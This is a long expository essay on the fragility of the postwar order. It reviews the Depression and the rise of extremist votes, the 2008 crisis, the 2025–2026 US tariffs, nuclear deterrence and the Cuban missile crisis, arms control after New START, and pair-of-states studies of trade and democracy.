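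Governments then raised tariffs. The American Smoot-Hawley Act of June 1930 increased duties on thousands of goods, and several trading partners retaliated. In 1932 Britain gave up free trade and began to favour trade with its empire, while Germany and Japan later built trade blocs of their own. The economist Jakob Madsen estimated in 2001 that world trade shrank by about 33 percent in real terms. He attributed 14 points of this to lower incomes, 13 to higher tariffs, and 6 to quotas and similar barriers. Some of the tariff increase was accidental, because many duties were a fixed sum per item and so took a larger share of the price as prices fell.

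Barriers therefore did more than half of the damage to trade, but they probably weren't the main reason output fell, at least in the United States, where exports were only about 5 percent of the economy. Their political effect may have been greater. If Azar Gat is right that closed markets make conquest profitable again, the trade blocs of the 1930s gave Germany and Japan a reason to expand that they had lacked while trade was open.

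### Hard times and extreme votes

The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in 1922 and 12 in 1942. The Depression can't explain all of that loss. Italy, Poland, Portugal and Lithuania already had authoritarian governments by 1929, and the German army ended several other democracies after 1938. In the 1930s, elected governments were also replaced from within by authoritarian ones in Germany, Austria, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria, Greece and Romania, and in Spain after a civil war. These eight cases in one decade suggest that the Depression contributed, but the earlier failures show that many of these democracies were weak before it began.

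A better test compares countries that suffered more with countries that suffered less. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) studied 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. They asked whether bad economic times were followed by gains for "anti-system" parties, which wanted to replace the system of government and not just the government. By comparing each country with itself over time, they removed the effect of fixed differences between countries.

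The average vote for such parties rose from under 4 percent before the Depression to almost 11 percent afterwards. This exaggerates the change because it compares the last election before the slump with each party's best result after it, so a party whose support merely fluctuated would also show a gain. In the main analysis, which avoids this problem by using all the elections, growth over the previous three years made a reliable difference to the fascist vote, but a bad year or two did not. Where fascists already had some support, a fall of about 13 percentage points in three-year growth went with a rise of 1.75 points in their vote.

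That effect is small compared with the rise in Germany's fascist vote. Three-year growth there fell from 18 percent in 1928 to −16 percent in 1932, which on these estimates should have added 4.7 points to the fascist vote. The actual rise was 40 points, or 19 if two older nationalist parties are counted as fascist throughout. The estimate for countries that had not been democracies before 1914 gives a larger predicted rise of 7.8 points. De Bromhead and colleagues describe this as over 40 percent of the German increase, which is true of the 19-point rise, but it is only about a fifth of the 40-point rise.

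Political history mattered at least as much to the fascist vote as the economy did. In countries that had been democratic before 1914, the fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points after 1929, and the link between growth and fascist support almost disappeared. In countries that had lost the First World War, the fascist vote rose by more than 8 points even excluding Germany, compared with 2.5 points elsewhere. The slump did not help communists in the same way, perhaps because Moscow had ordered them to treat social democrats as their main enemy.

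The result also depends partly on Germany. When the researchers dropped it, along with elections held less than three years apart, the effect of growth shrank and was statistically significant only in the version that allowed for differences between periods. They acknowledge that the rise of extremists might also slow growth by scaring off investors. But the finding held when they measured growth a year earlier, which makes it less likely that this reverse effect explains the whole result.

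Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2021), in *Financial crises and political radicalization*, avoided differences between countries by comparing German cities that had strong ties to Danat Bank with cities that did not. They found that the Nazi vote rose more where the bank's failure did more damage. The two groups of cities had been alike before the crisis, with no sign that their votes were already diverging.

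Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis, but *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), the journal version of the study, found that the Nazis gained few extra votes in cities exposed to its collapse. Nazi propaganda had targeted Danat, whose head was Jewish, but not Dresdner. Economic loss seems to have helped the Nazis most where they had already told people whom to blame. But a comparison between cities can't show how many votes the banking crisis won them nationally. Their vote share had already risen from under 3 percent in 1928 to 18 percent in September 1930, ten months before Danat closed, and it reached 37 percent in July 1932.

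*Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) provides the longest record, covering more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. After financial crises, the far-right share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average, for example from 6 percent of the vote to about 8. Government majorities shrank, and parliaments became more divided. DeLong (2015), in *Must-Read*, quotes their finding that neither ordinary recessions nor severe shocks of other kinds had these effects. This may be because people see a recession as bad luck but blame somebody for a banking crisis, particularly when the state rescues the bankers.

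This sample probably understates the danger, because it includes only countries that are rich today and a country drops out of the data when its democracy fails and it stops holding elections. Together, the three studies make a good case that financial crises and long slumps help the far right. But far-right gains lead to dictatorship much less regularly. The United States had a deeper depression than Germany and remained a democracy. In Germany, President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, after the Nazi vote had fallen to 33 percent, because conservative politicians thought they could control him.

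### From depression to war

German military spending rose from about 1 percent of national income in 1933 to nearly 20 percent in 1938. The slump helped put Hitler in a position to do this, but his aim predated it. In the mid-1920s, when the German economy was recovering, *Mein Kampf* had already called for the conquest of land in Eastern Europe.

The Depression may also have started Japan's turn to conquest, but economic recovery did not stop it. Falling silk prices had impoverished Japanese farmers by September 1931, when army officers seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. Japan left the gold standard that December and recovered faster than most countries, yet the army's power kept growing. In 1936 rebel officers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had engineered the recovery and then tried to hold down military spending.

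The slump may also have contributed to war by weakening the countries that might have resisted. Britain and France rearmed late, partly to save money, and the US Congress passed a series of neutrality laws. But memories of the First World War had already made voters in all three countries reluctant to fight.

Germany and Japan count as a single test, because they faced the same depression and ended up in the same war. Smaller slumps were common in the decades after the Franco-Prussian War ended in 1871, yet Europe's great powers did not fight one another again until 1914. The 1930s show that a depression can lead to great-power war, but no one can reliably estimate the probability from one global episode.

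### Four later shocks

The postwar order has survived the large shocks since 1970, which suggests that it is less brittle than the interwar one. The United States, its main sponsor, caused the first shock. In August 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports, which broke trade rules that the United States had done most to write. The surcharge lasted four months, until other governments agreed to revalue their currencies. Oil prices then quadrupled, and by 1975 the volume of world goods trade was falling by about 7 percent a year, but no general tariff war followed. Soldiers took power in Argentina in 1976, but Portugal, Greece and Spain all moved from dictatorship to democracy between 1974 and 1978.

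The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a war between great powers. Russia then had a worse depression than Germany had in the 1930s, with output falling by roughly 40 percent between 1990 and 1998. An ultranationalist party came first in the 1993 parliamentary election with 23 percent of the vote. Russia did not attack its neighbours on a large scale then, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, several years after incomes had recovered. Economic collapse may have led to resentment, authoritarian rule and conquest, as in the 1930s but more slowly. However, if the link can take 20 or 30 years, it is hard to test, because almost any later war would fit it. The Soviet collapse is also a weak test of the Western institutions, because they lost an opponent and soon gained members.

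The pandemic of 2020 caused the sharpest yearly fall in trade since 2009, according to the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*. In the first months, about 80 governments restricted exports of masks, medicines and other supplies. Trade rebounded in 2021, partly because governments spent enormous sums to keep firms and households solvent. This recovery fits Funke and colleagues' finding that non-financial shocks do less political damage than financial crises, so it is weak evidence of how the international order would cope with another banking collapse.

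### 1929 and 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is the best comparison because it began much like the slump of 1929, though the two later diverged. Eichengreen and O'Rourke compared the two slumps month by month and reported in 2009 that world industrial output had fallen about as fast in the first year as it had after 1929, and that trade had fallen faster.

| | After 1929 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
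| World trade volume | Fell by a quarter to a third in three years | Fell by about 12% in 2009 and regained its earlier level in 2010 |
| US output | Fell by 26% in four years | Fell by 4% in a year and a half |
| US banks | About 9,000 failed, with little public help | 465 failed from 2008 to 2012, while the state rescued the largest |
| Trade policy | Tariffs, quotas and closed blocs | Leading economies pledged restraint and mostly kept to it |
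| Democracies in Europe | Eight gave way to authoritarian rule from within | No coups, though Hungary's government weakened courts and the press after 2010 |

Policy is the most likely reason the 2008 crisis did not repeat the 1930s. Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system within weeks of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Deposit insurance, which the United States had introduced in 1933, stopped most runs by ordinary savers. The Federal Reserve lent hundreds of billions of dollars to foreign central banks, whose own banks owed debts in dollars. It could do so because it no longer had to protect gold reserves. The postwar Bretton Woods system, which tied the dollar to gold, would have made the rescue harder if it had survived.

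Greece had less room to act because it used the euro and couldn't devalue, and its lenders demanded spending cuts much like those made under the gold standard. Output fell by about a quarter between 2007 and 2013, well beyond Germany's loss after 1929, and unemployment passed 27 percent. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, rose from 0.3 percent of the vote in 2009 to 7 percent in 2012 and stayed near that level until 2015, but Greek democracy survived. European governments and the International Monetary Fund lent the country almost €300 billion, whereas Germany's attempts to borrow abroad in the summer of 1931 largely failed. Greece had also not recently lost a world war, so the loans may not be the only reason its democracy survived.

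These episodes count against the strongest version of the fragility claim, that one severe shock would end both peace and prosperity. They fit Allison's picture of a dam in constant need of repair fairly well. Governments intervened quickly and on a huge scale in 1971, 2008 and 2020, in 2008 partly because they had studied the 1930s. We can't tell from the record what would have happened if they hadn't intervened.

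### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In each of those crises the United States either led the effort to repair the damage or soon went back to following the rules. Since 2025 it has been the main source of disruption. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner. In *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, Krugman (2026) calculates that the original plan would have raised the average US tariff from about 2.5 percent to about 20 percent, roughly the level under Smoot-Hawley, and calls it a break with 90 years of policy.

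The actual rates have been lower and very unstable. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs based on emergency powers (McClelland and Wong 2026, *TPC Tariff Tracker*), and the administration brought in temporary replacements within days. In July it replaced those with duties of mostly 10 to 12.5 percent on more than 80 countries, citing forced labour (Tax Policy Center, *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs*). In late November it accused 14 large trading partners of building too much industrial capacity and proposed further tariffs. Gundermann (2026, *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*) expects these to hinder American efforts against overcapacity. The Tax Foundation has counted more than 50 changes to US tariffs since January 2025 (cited in Rainey 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*).

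The Tax Foundation puts the average tariff rate at 12 percent and expects the new round to raise it above 14. Krugman puts the current rate at about 7 percent after exemptions and workarounds. The estimates probably differ because the first uses official rates and the second uses what importers actually pay. Both are several times the old rate.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the postwar trade rules in 1995, has limited means of responding. Its appeals court stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can still appeal, but the court cannot hear the appeal. The system's central rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a member that offers a lower tariff to one country to offer it to all members. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) estimates that the share of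 world goods trade on these terms fell from about 80 percent to 72 percent by the end of February 2026. That measure shows whether a tariff departs from the rule but not by how much, so it did not change when a deal in May 2025 sharply cut tariffs between the United States and China.

Other restrictions have spread too. In its November report on trade measures, the WTO (2026) counted 333 new restrictive or similar measures in the first half of 2026, compared with 300 in all of 2025. Import restrictions introduced since 2009 and still in force cover 21.3 percent of world imports, the highest share on record. The WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026) reports another record for the G20, the group of large economies that promised restraint in 2008. Governments also introduced 466 measures to make trade easier, although many were temporary responses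 to disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz after the war with Iran began.

Trade volumes have kept growing even as trade rules have weakened. World goods trade grew by 4.6 percent in 2025, nearly twice as fast as the WTO had forecast that October. In October 2026 the WTO doubled its forecast for that year to 3.9 percent. The World Bank finds that total trade in goods and services is about 3 percent above its 2010–2024 trend. *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projects that trade will reach about $41 trillion in 2026, up more than $5 trillion. That increase of roughly 14 percent is far larger than the growth in volume, so it must come mostly from higher prices and exchange rates.

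One reason is that other countries have mostly not copied the United States. According to the WTO, by February 2026 the average tariff had risen by 11 percentage points in the United States, 1.8 in Canada and 0.8 in China. Exporters could also sell to other markets. US imports from China fell by 29 percent in 2025, according to eTrade for all, an online trade information service, but China's total exports grew by 9.2 percent in volume as its firms sold more elsewhere. In the early 1930s, by contrast, most large markets were closing at once, so exporters had few other places to sell.

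The other reason, the AI boom, may not last. Semiconductors, servers and other goods used for AI accounted for 47 percent of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9% as AI boom* (2026). The United States exempts many of these goods from its tariffs, so the new barriers barely affect the fastest-growing part of world trade. Other goods supplied the rest of the growth, so the boom doesn't explain all of it, but a fall in AI investment would show how much damage the tariffs have done.

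*WTO warns of 'most serious and sustained' trade disruptions* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports the WTO's projection that a reversal of the trading system could gradually lower world output, leaving it about 5 percent lower by 2050. That is a third of what the Depression destroyed in three years. The projection covers the effect of trade barriers alone, whereas governments in the 1930s raised barriers while incomes were collapsing and unemployed voters were demanding protection. The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 took effect during an investment boom. Trading partners have not yet had to choose between restraint and retaliation in a deep recession without the United States setting an example of restraint.

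## Nuclear weapons and the Cuban missile crisis

Many scholars credit nuclear weapons, rather than alliances or trade rules, with the peace among the great powers. The bomb is also the closest precedent for a technology that might undo the postwar order, because no earlier weapon increased destructive power so suddenly. American analysts calculated that about 220 heavy bombers carrying ordinary bombs would have been needed to match the damage one aircraft did to Hiroshima in August 1945. Seven years later, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb roughly 700 times as powerful. The Korean armistice was signed within nine months of that test, and no great powers have fought each other since.

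### How deterrence works

Suppose a government values conquering a neighbour at *G*, expects nuclear retaliation to do it harm *C*, and puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. Attacking makes sense only if *G* > *p* × *C*. If the loss of its cities would be a thousand times as large as the gain from conquest, a chance of retaliation above 0.1 percent makes the attack not worthwhile. Full-scale war between nuclear states is therefore irrational even for a leader who thinks the other side is probably bluffing.

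Nuclear deterrence works only if the victim has a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Early bombers and missiles stood in the open and took a long time to prepare, so a government that expected an attack had a reason to fire first, much as the generals of July 1914 had a reason to mobilise first. Missile submarines, which began patrols in 1960, removed most of that pressure, as did hardened silos and mobile launchers, because a government that could still retaliate after an attack had time to check whether a warning was real.

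By the same arithmetic, nuclear weapons give little protection against small attacks. Nobody expects a government to sacrifice its capital for a hilltop, so *p* is tiny, and even a modest gain can exceed *p* × *C*. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. The safer two states feel from nuclear war, the freer they may feel to fight on a smaller scale. The risk that a small clash will get out of control keeps *p* above zero, which restrains them.

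Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, formally models that restraint. In the model, the temptation to strike first depends on how well the other side's weapons would survive and on what each side expects the other to do. When either side has a reason to strike first, conventional war becomes much less likely, because any fighting might turn nuclear. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate therefore make nuclear war less likely but also remove one reason to avoid a conventional war.

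### October 1962

In 1962 the United States had about 17 times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to narrow this gap and partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later.

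Kennedy and most of his advisers at first leaned towards bombing the missile sites. But Moscow did not know the Americans had found the missiles, so Kennedy and his advisers could argue in secret for six days, and he settled on a naval blockade. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to back down and left the air strike available if he refused. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back before reaching the blockade line, but work on the missile sites continued.

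The most dangerous day was 27 October. Khrushchev had offered the night before to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. That day he also demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Soviet officers in Cuba, without asking Moscow, shot down an American spy plane and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but he decided to wait.

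That same day American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. It was one of four diesel submarines on their way to Cuba, and each carried a nuclear-tipped torpedo, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. The destroyers dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The US government had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the crews apparently never received the message. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) shows that the submarines had unreliable radios and failing equipment, and that the Americans hunting them did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

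*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an account by Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard the submarine. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

Popular versions are more dramatic. A 2002 newspaper report, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, credits Arkhipov's intervention alone with preventing an attack, and quotes the National Security Archive's director as saying that Arkhipov "saved the world". Orlov described a consultation, with no formal veto, and the National Security Archive (2012) calls even his account controversial. Arkhipov avoided discussing the torpedo when he spoke at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He described a different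 danger after the submarine had surfaced. An American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, and the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Arkhipov said, in remarks published by the National Security Archive, that nobody would have asked once they were under water whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. How close B-59 came to firing is uncertain, but Savitsky clearly had a nuclear weapon, no contact with Moscow and some reason to think that war had begun.

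The leaders were badly informed too. American intelligence thought there were perhaps 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. There were more than 40,000, with about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. Kennedy's military chiefs recommended invading without knowing about those weapons. Khrushchev had expected to finish the sites before anyone noticed, and could not tell how long Kennedy would resist the advice to attack.

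On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba, and said that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months if Moscow kept that part secret. Khrushchev accepted the next morning, broadcasting his reply over the radio to save time. The United States had removed the missiles from Turkey by April 1963, and its officials concealed the trade for about 25 years.

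International institutions played only a small part in settling the crisis. The Organization of American States endorsed the blockade, which gave it some legal cover, and an appeal from the UN secretary-general gave Khrushchev a face-saving reason to hold back his ships. If anything, NATO made a settlement harder, since Kennedy kept his promise to remove US missiles from Turkey secret largely so that European allies wouldn't think he would bargain away their defence.

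### Reading the near misses

Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. Douglas Dillon, his Treasury secretary, who attended the same meetings, thought the risk of nuclear war had been close to zero. The crisis's peaceful end is consistent with either estimate.

Both sides' warning systems also gave false alarms. In November 1979 a training program was mistakenly loaded into the American system, and screens showed a mass Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would be much bigger.

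A longer list of near misses shows that dangerous moments were common, but each one that ended harmlessly is slight evidence that such moments seldom lead to war. Suppose there have been ten since 1945. If each had a 1-in-5 chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 11 percent. At 1 in 100 it was 90 percent, and at 1 in 1,000 it was 99 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against a very high risk per incident, but it is only weak evidence for 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100, even though the risk at 1 in 100 is ten times as high.

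The details of each incident are more informative than the number of incidents. A near miss is evidence of restraint if ordinary procedures or several people independently would have stopped it, and of luck if everything depended on who was on duty. In October 1962, the leaders' conduct looks like restraint, since Kennedy and Khrushchev each passed up chances to escalate and gave up something he had said he would keep. Events further down the chain of command look more like luck. Arkhipov could just as easily have sailed on one of the other three submarines, and the officers who shot down the spy plane acted on their own. Yet three of the four submarines surfaced under American pursuit and none of them fired, so Arkhipov's presence was not the only thing preventing a nuclear attack.

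Deterrence is meant to influence leaders who weigh costs, and it seems to have done so in 1962. Kennedy was deterred even though the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States, because a handful could have destroyed American cities. Deterrence is much less likely to influence a captain who thinks the war has already started.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Researchers have tested statistically whether pairs of states fight less when both have nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) finds that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both have them, but that disputes and wars become more likely when only one does.

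Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, report that some statistical estimates implied two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. No historical record could support that number. If two hostile states normally had a 1 percent chance of war each year, two nuclear states would fight once every 270 million years. By 2000, the combined record of all pairs of nuclear states covered only about 600 years. Such figures typically arise when a category in the data contains no wars. The best estimate of the risk is then zero, and the calculation stops at some arbitrary number close to it.

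India and Pakistan have fought a war as nuclear states. Both tested weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani troops secretly occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought from May 1999 to drive them out, and in July Pakistan agreed under American pressure to withdraw. The fighting caused slightly more than 1,000 battle deaths, the threshold for classifying it as a war.

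Bell and Miller, using methods better suited to such rare events, found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They were also not significantly more or less aggressive below the level of war, which counts against the stability–instability paradox. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence, because one war in 600 pair-years is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere between about 1 in 110 and 1 in 25,000. The pairs also include friends such as Britain and France, which were very unlikely to fight anyway.

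India and Pakistan make a better comparison because the same two countries fought both before and after their nuclear tests of 1998. They fought three wars in the 51 years before the tests and one in the 28 years since, but that difference in frequency is too small to mean anything. The difference in size is clearer, with smaller conflicts since the tests. The war of 1965 killed about 7,000 soldiers and the war of 1971 about 11,000. In 1999 India ordered its air force not to cross the Line of Control in Kashmir, even though this made the fighting harder. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days and then stopped.

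This suggests that nuclear weapons do more to limit how far fighting escalates than to prevent it from starting. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, report a similar pattern for all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, but nuclear states faced crises about as often as other states did. This limit on escalation would also explain why states clashed often during the Cold War while the great powers avoided war with each other after Korea.

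Some of the violence may have moved elsewhere. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them. They argue that earlier studies disagreed because they omitted these conflicts. If so, the paradox is partly right, but the harm falls mainly on third countries.

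Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear weapons make states bolder. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between two states when only one had nuclear weapons, and they attribute this to new nuclear powers taking on wider interests. *Does the bomb really embolden* reanalyses their data and finds that the result depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world, however remote from each other, and on pooling them as if they were alike. When differences between pairs are handled in other ways, it is much less clear that nuclear weapons embolden states, but the deterrent effect remains.

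### Would the peace have held without the bomb?

In "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons" (*International Security*, 1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that the leaders of 1945 had enough reasons to avoid another world war even without nuclear weapons. The last one had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and both superpowers had come out of it with most of what they wanted. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invading the West, and American industry had just shown that it could outproduce any enemy in a long war. Mueller accepted that nuclear weapons made war more frightening, but he compared this to the difference between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one, since a sane person would do neither.

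The early Cold War partly supports him. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe and the United States did not use its monopoly to start a war. In 1950 China, which had no nuclear weapons, attacked the army of the United States, which had hundreds. Neither event fits a simple account in which nuclear weapons determine who fights. The Soviet Union also did not have a dependable second-strike force until the mid-1960s, more than a decade after the great powers had stopped fighting.

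Mueller's argument is weaker on how destructive governments expect a war to be. In 1914 several governments wrongly expected a short war, but in 1940 Germany did defeat France in six weeks. A leader planning a conventional war can hope for a similarly quick victory, but nobody can plausibly hope to win a nuclear war with few losses. If memory alone could keep the peace, the First World War should have prevented the Second. Mueller replies that the second war in Europe happened mainly because of Hitler. That may be true, but then peace without nuclear weapons would depend on no similar leader taking power in a strong country.

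Both explanations could be right for different decades. Exhaustion from the war and satisfaction with the settlement may have been enough to keep the peace in 1950. They do less to prevent war in 2026, when almost nobody in power remembers the Second World War and both China and Russia want territorial changes, but the damage a nuclear war would do is as obvious as ever.

### What deterrence leaves for alliances to do

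If nuclear deterrence is the main reason the great powers have not fought each other since 1945, the view that institutions kept the peace is seriously weakened, because the great powers would still be afraid to fight even if courts, trade rules and the United Nations all decayed. The decline of the WTO since 2019 would then be bad for incomes but would be little evidence of a greater risk of war.

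Deterrence doesn't cover every pair of great powers, however. The seven on the Correlates of War list form 21 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Most likely reason for peace |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, Britain and France with Russia and China, and Russia with China | 7 | Each side can retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| Germany and Japan with Russia and China | 4 | An American promise to retaliate |
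| The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan with one another | 10 | Alliances, trade and democracy |

The bomb by itself explains peace in a third of the pairs, though these include the most dangerous ones. In four more, it works only through an institution, the alliance with the United States. If Germany and Japan stopped believing the American promise to defend them, they could build their own weapons, but for some years they would lack a secure second-strike force, and rivals might be tempted to attack. A post on the political science blog Good Authority describes how both superpowers considered striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964. The post also summarises the view of the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who worried less about the spread of nuclear weapons. China arguably became less aggressive after it had the bomb.

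The history of nuclear weapons also counts against the fourth step of the argument, that a powerful technology could make the institutions fail. The postwar order survived the bomb, which probably strengthened NATO, since European governments wanted American protection. But this happened because second-strike forces made retaliation nearly certain and a first strike pointless. A technology with the opposite effect, such as AI that could locate submarines, would be much more dangerous. Even with the bomb, the order survived the first two decades partly by luck.

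### Arms control before and after New START

Governments took a long time to build institutions around the bomb itself.

| Agreement | Time in negotiation | Years after Hiroshima | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | About six months | 18 | Linked Washington and Moscow directly |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 5 years | 18 | Banned all but underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 10 years from the first proposal | 23 | Barred most states from getting the bomb |
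| SALT I (1972) | 2½ years | 27 | Froze numbers of missile launchers and restricted missile defences |
| START (1991) | 9 years | 46 | Made the first large cuts in long-range weapons |
| New START (2010) | 1 year | 65 | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers |

The first two agreements followed within a year of the Cuban crisis, because it had frightened both governments and shown them that their communications were too slow. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. The great powers had already avoided war with one another for a decade before these agreements, and they did so for another nine years before the first limits on their arsenals. Peace in those years therefore didn't depend on such limits, though they may have made it safer later. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in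 1986 to about 12,000.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral arms control treaty after nearly half a century (Good Authority, *Good to Know*, 2026). President Putin had offered in September 2025 to respect the treaty's limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Hours after the treaty lapsed, Trump described it as "badly negotiated" and called for a new one (Sasipornkarn, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, 2026). American officials want the next treaty to include China and to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. China says the two larger nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first.

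No negotiations have followed. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, had already said more in 2022.

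The old limits seem to be holding for now. Russia says it will keep to them as long as the United States does. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, counts 659 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers for the United States, 540 for Russia and about 492 for China, all below the expired cap of 700. But the American and Russian figures date from September 2022, when the two countries last exchanged data, and analysts can use satellite images to count launchers but not the warheads inside them. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could load extra warheads faster than the Americans if both abandoned the limits. China has more than 600 warheads and is on course for over 1,000 by 2030. Lewis proposes that all three countries pledge to stay under 700 launchers, which would require no cuts and no inspections. The pledge would not stop any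 of them from adding warheads, so it would mainly give them time for talks.

American plans are also changing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would put less weight on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they do much harm. That aim has long driven arms races, because each new weapon on one side gives the other side another target to destroy and another threat its own weapons must survive. Dropping it would amount to accepting that China has a second-strike force. The review would also give more weight to short-range weapons and limited nuclear strikes in regional wars, where an American president's threat to destroy whole countries is hard to believe. Having more options for limited strikes could deter small attacks more credibly, but it also makes it easier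 to start a nuclear war in the belief that it will stay small.

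## Trade, democracy and international organisations: the evidence from pairs of states

Trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations are the usual explanations for the peace among the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, which nuclear deterrence explains poorly. The philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed roughly this combination in *Perpetual Peace* in 1795, when there were hardly any democracies to test it on. Political scientists have since studied thousands of pairs of countries and found that two democracies very rarely fight each other. Trade seems to have a smaller effect, and the effect of organisations is uncertain.

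### How the studies work

Each observation is one pair of states in one year, such as France and Germany in 1925. The researcher records whether a conflict began between them that year, along with how much they traded, how democratic they were, how many international organisations they both belonged to, and other factors such as the distance between them. A regression then estimates how the chance of conflict changes with each factor when the others stay the same.

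Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, applied this method to nearly 10,000 pairs between 1885 and 1992. Because wars are so rare, they studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. That category includes some trivial incidents, such as the Peruvian navy's seizures of American fishing boats, so they also looked separately at fatal disputes, which kill at least one soldier. They measured the main possible causes as follows:

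- **Democracy.** Each state has a score from −10 to +10, and the pair gets the score of its less democratic member, because one state is enough to start a fight.
- **Trade.** They divided the trade between the two states by each one's GDP and used the lower figure, which belongs to the state with less to lose.
- **Organisations.** They counted the organisations that both states belonged to, relative to the average for that year.

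The study measures a pair of states' shared memberships in international organisations relative to the average at the time, so it can only show whether pairs with more shared memberships than others were more peaceful. It can't show whether the great expansion of international organisations after 1945 made the world more peaceful, because if every pair doubled its shared memberships, each would still have the same number relative to the average.

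Rich countries tend to be democratic, trade heavily, form alliances and join international organisations. All of this was true of France and West Germany within about a decade of 1945, so their history alone can't show which of these factors helped keep the peace between them. A regression can separate the factors' effects only if enough pairs of states have some of them without the others.

Peace also encourages trade. Oneal and Russett estimated that a fatal dispute reduces trade between the two countries by about 33 percent in the following year and 26 percent in the year after that. To find out whether trade also affects conflict, they used a test devised by the economist Clive Granger and found that past trade helps to predict disputes after accounting for the pair's previous disputes. But merchants who expect conflict may leave before it starts, in which case falling trade would predict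 conflict without causing it.

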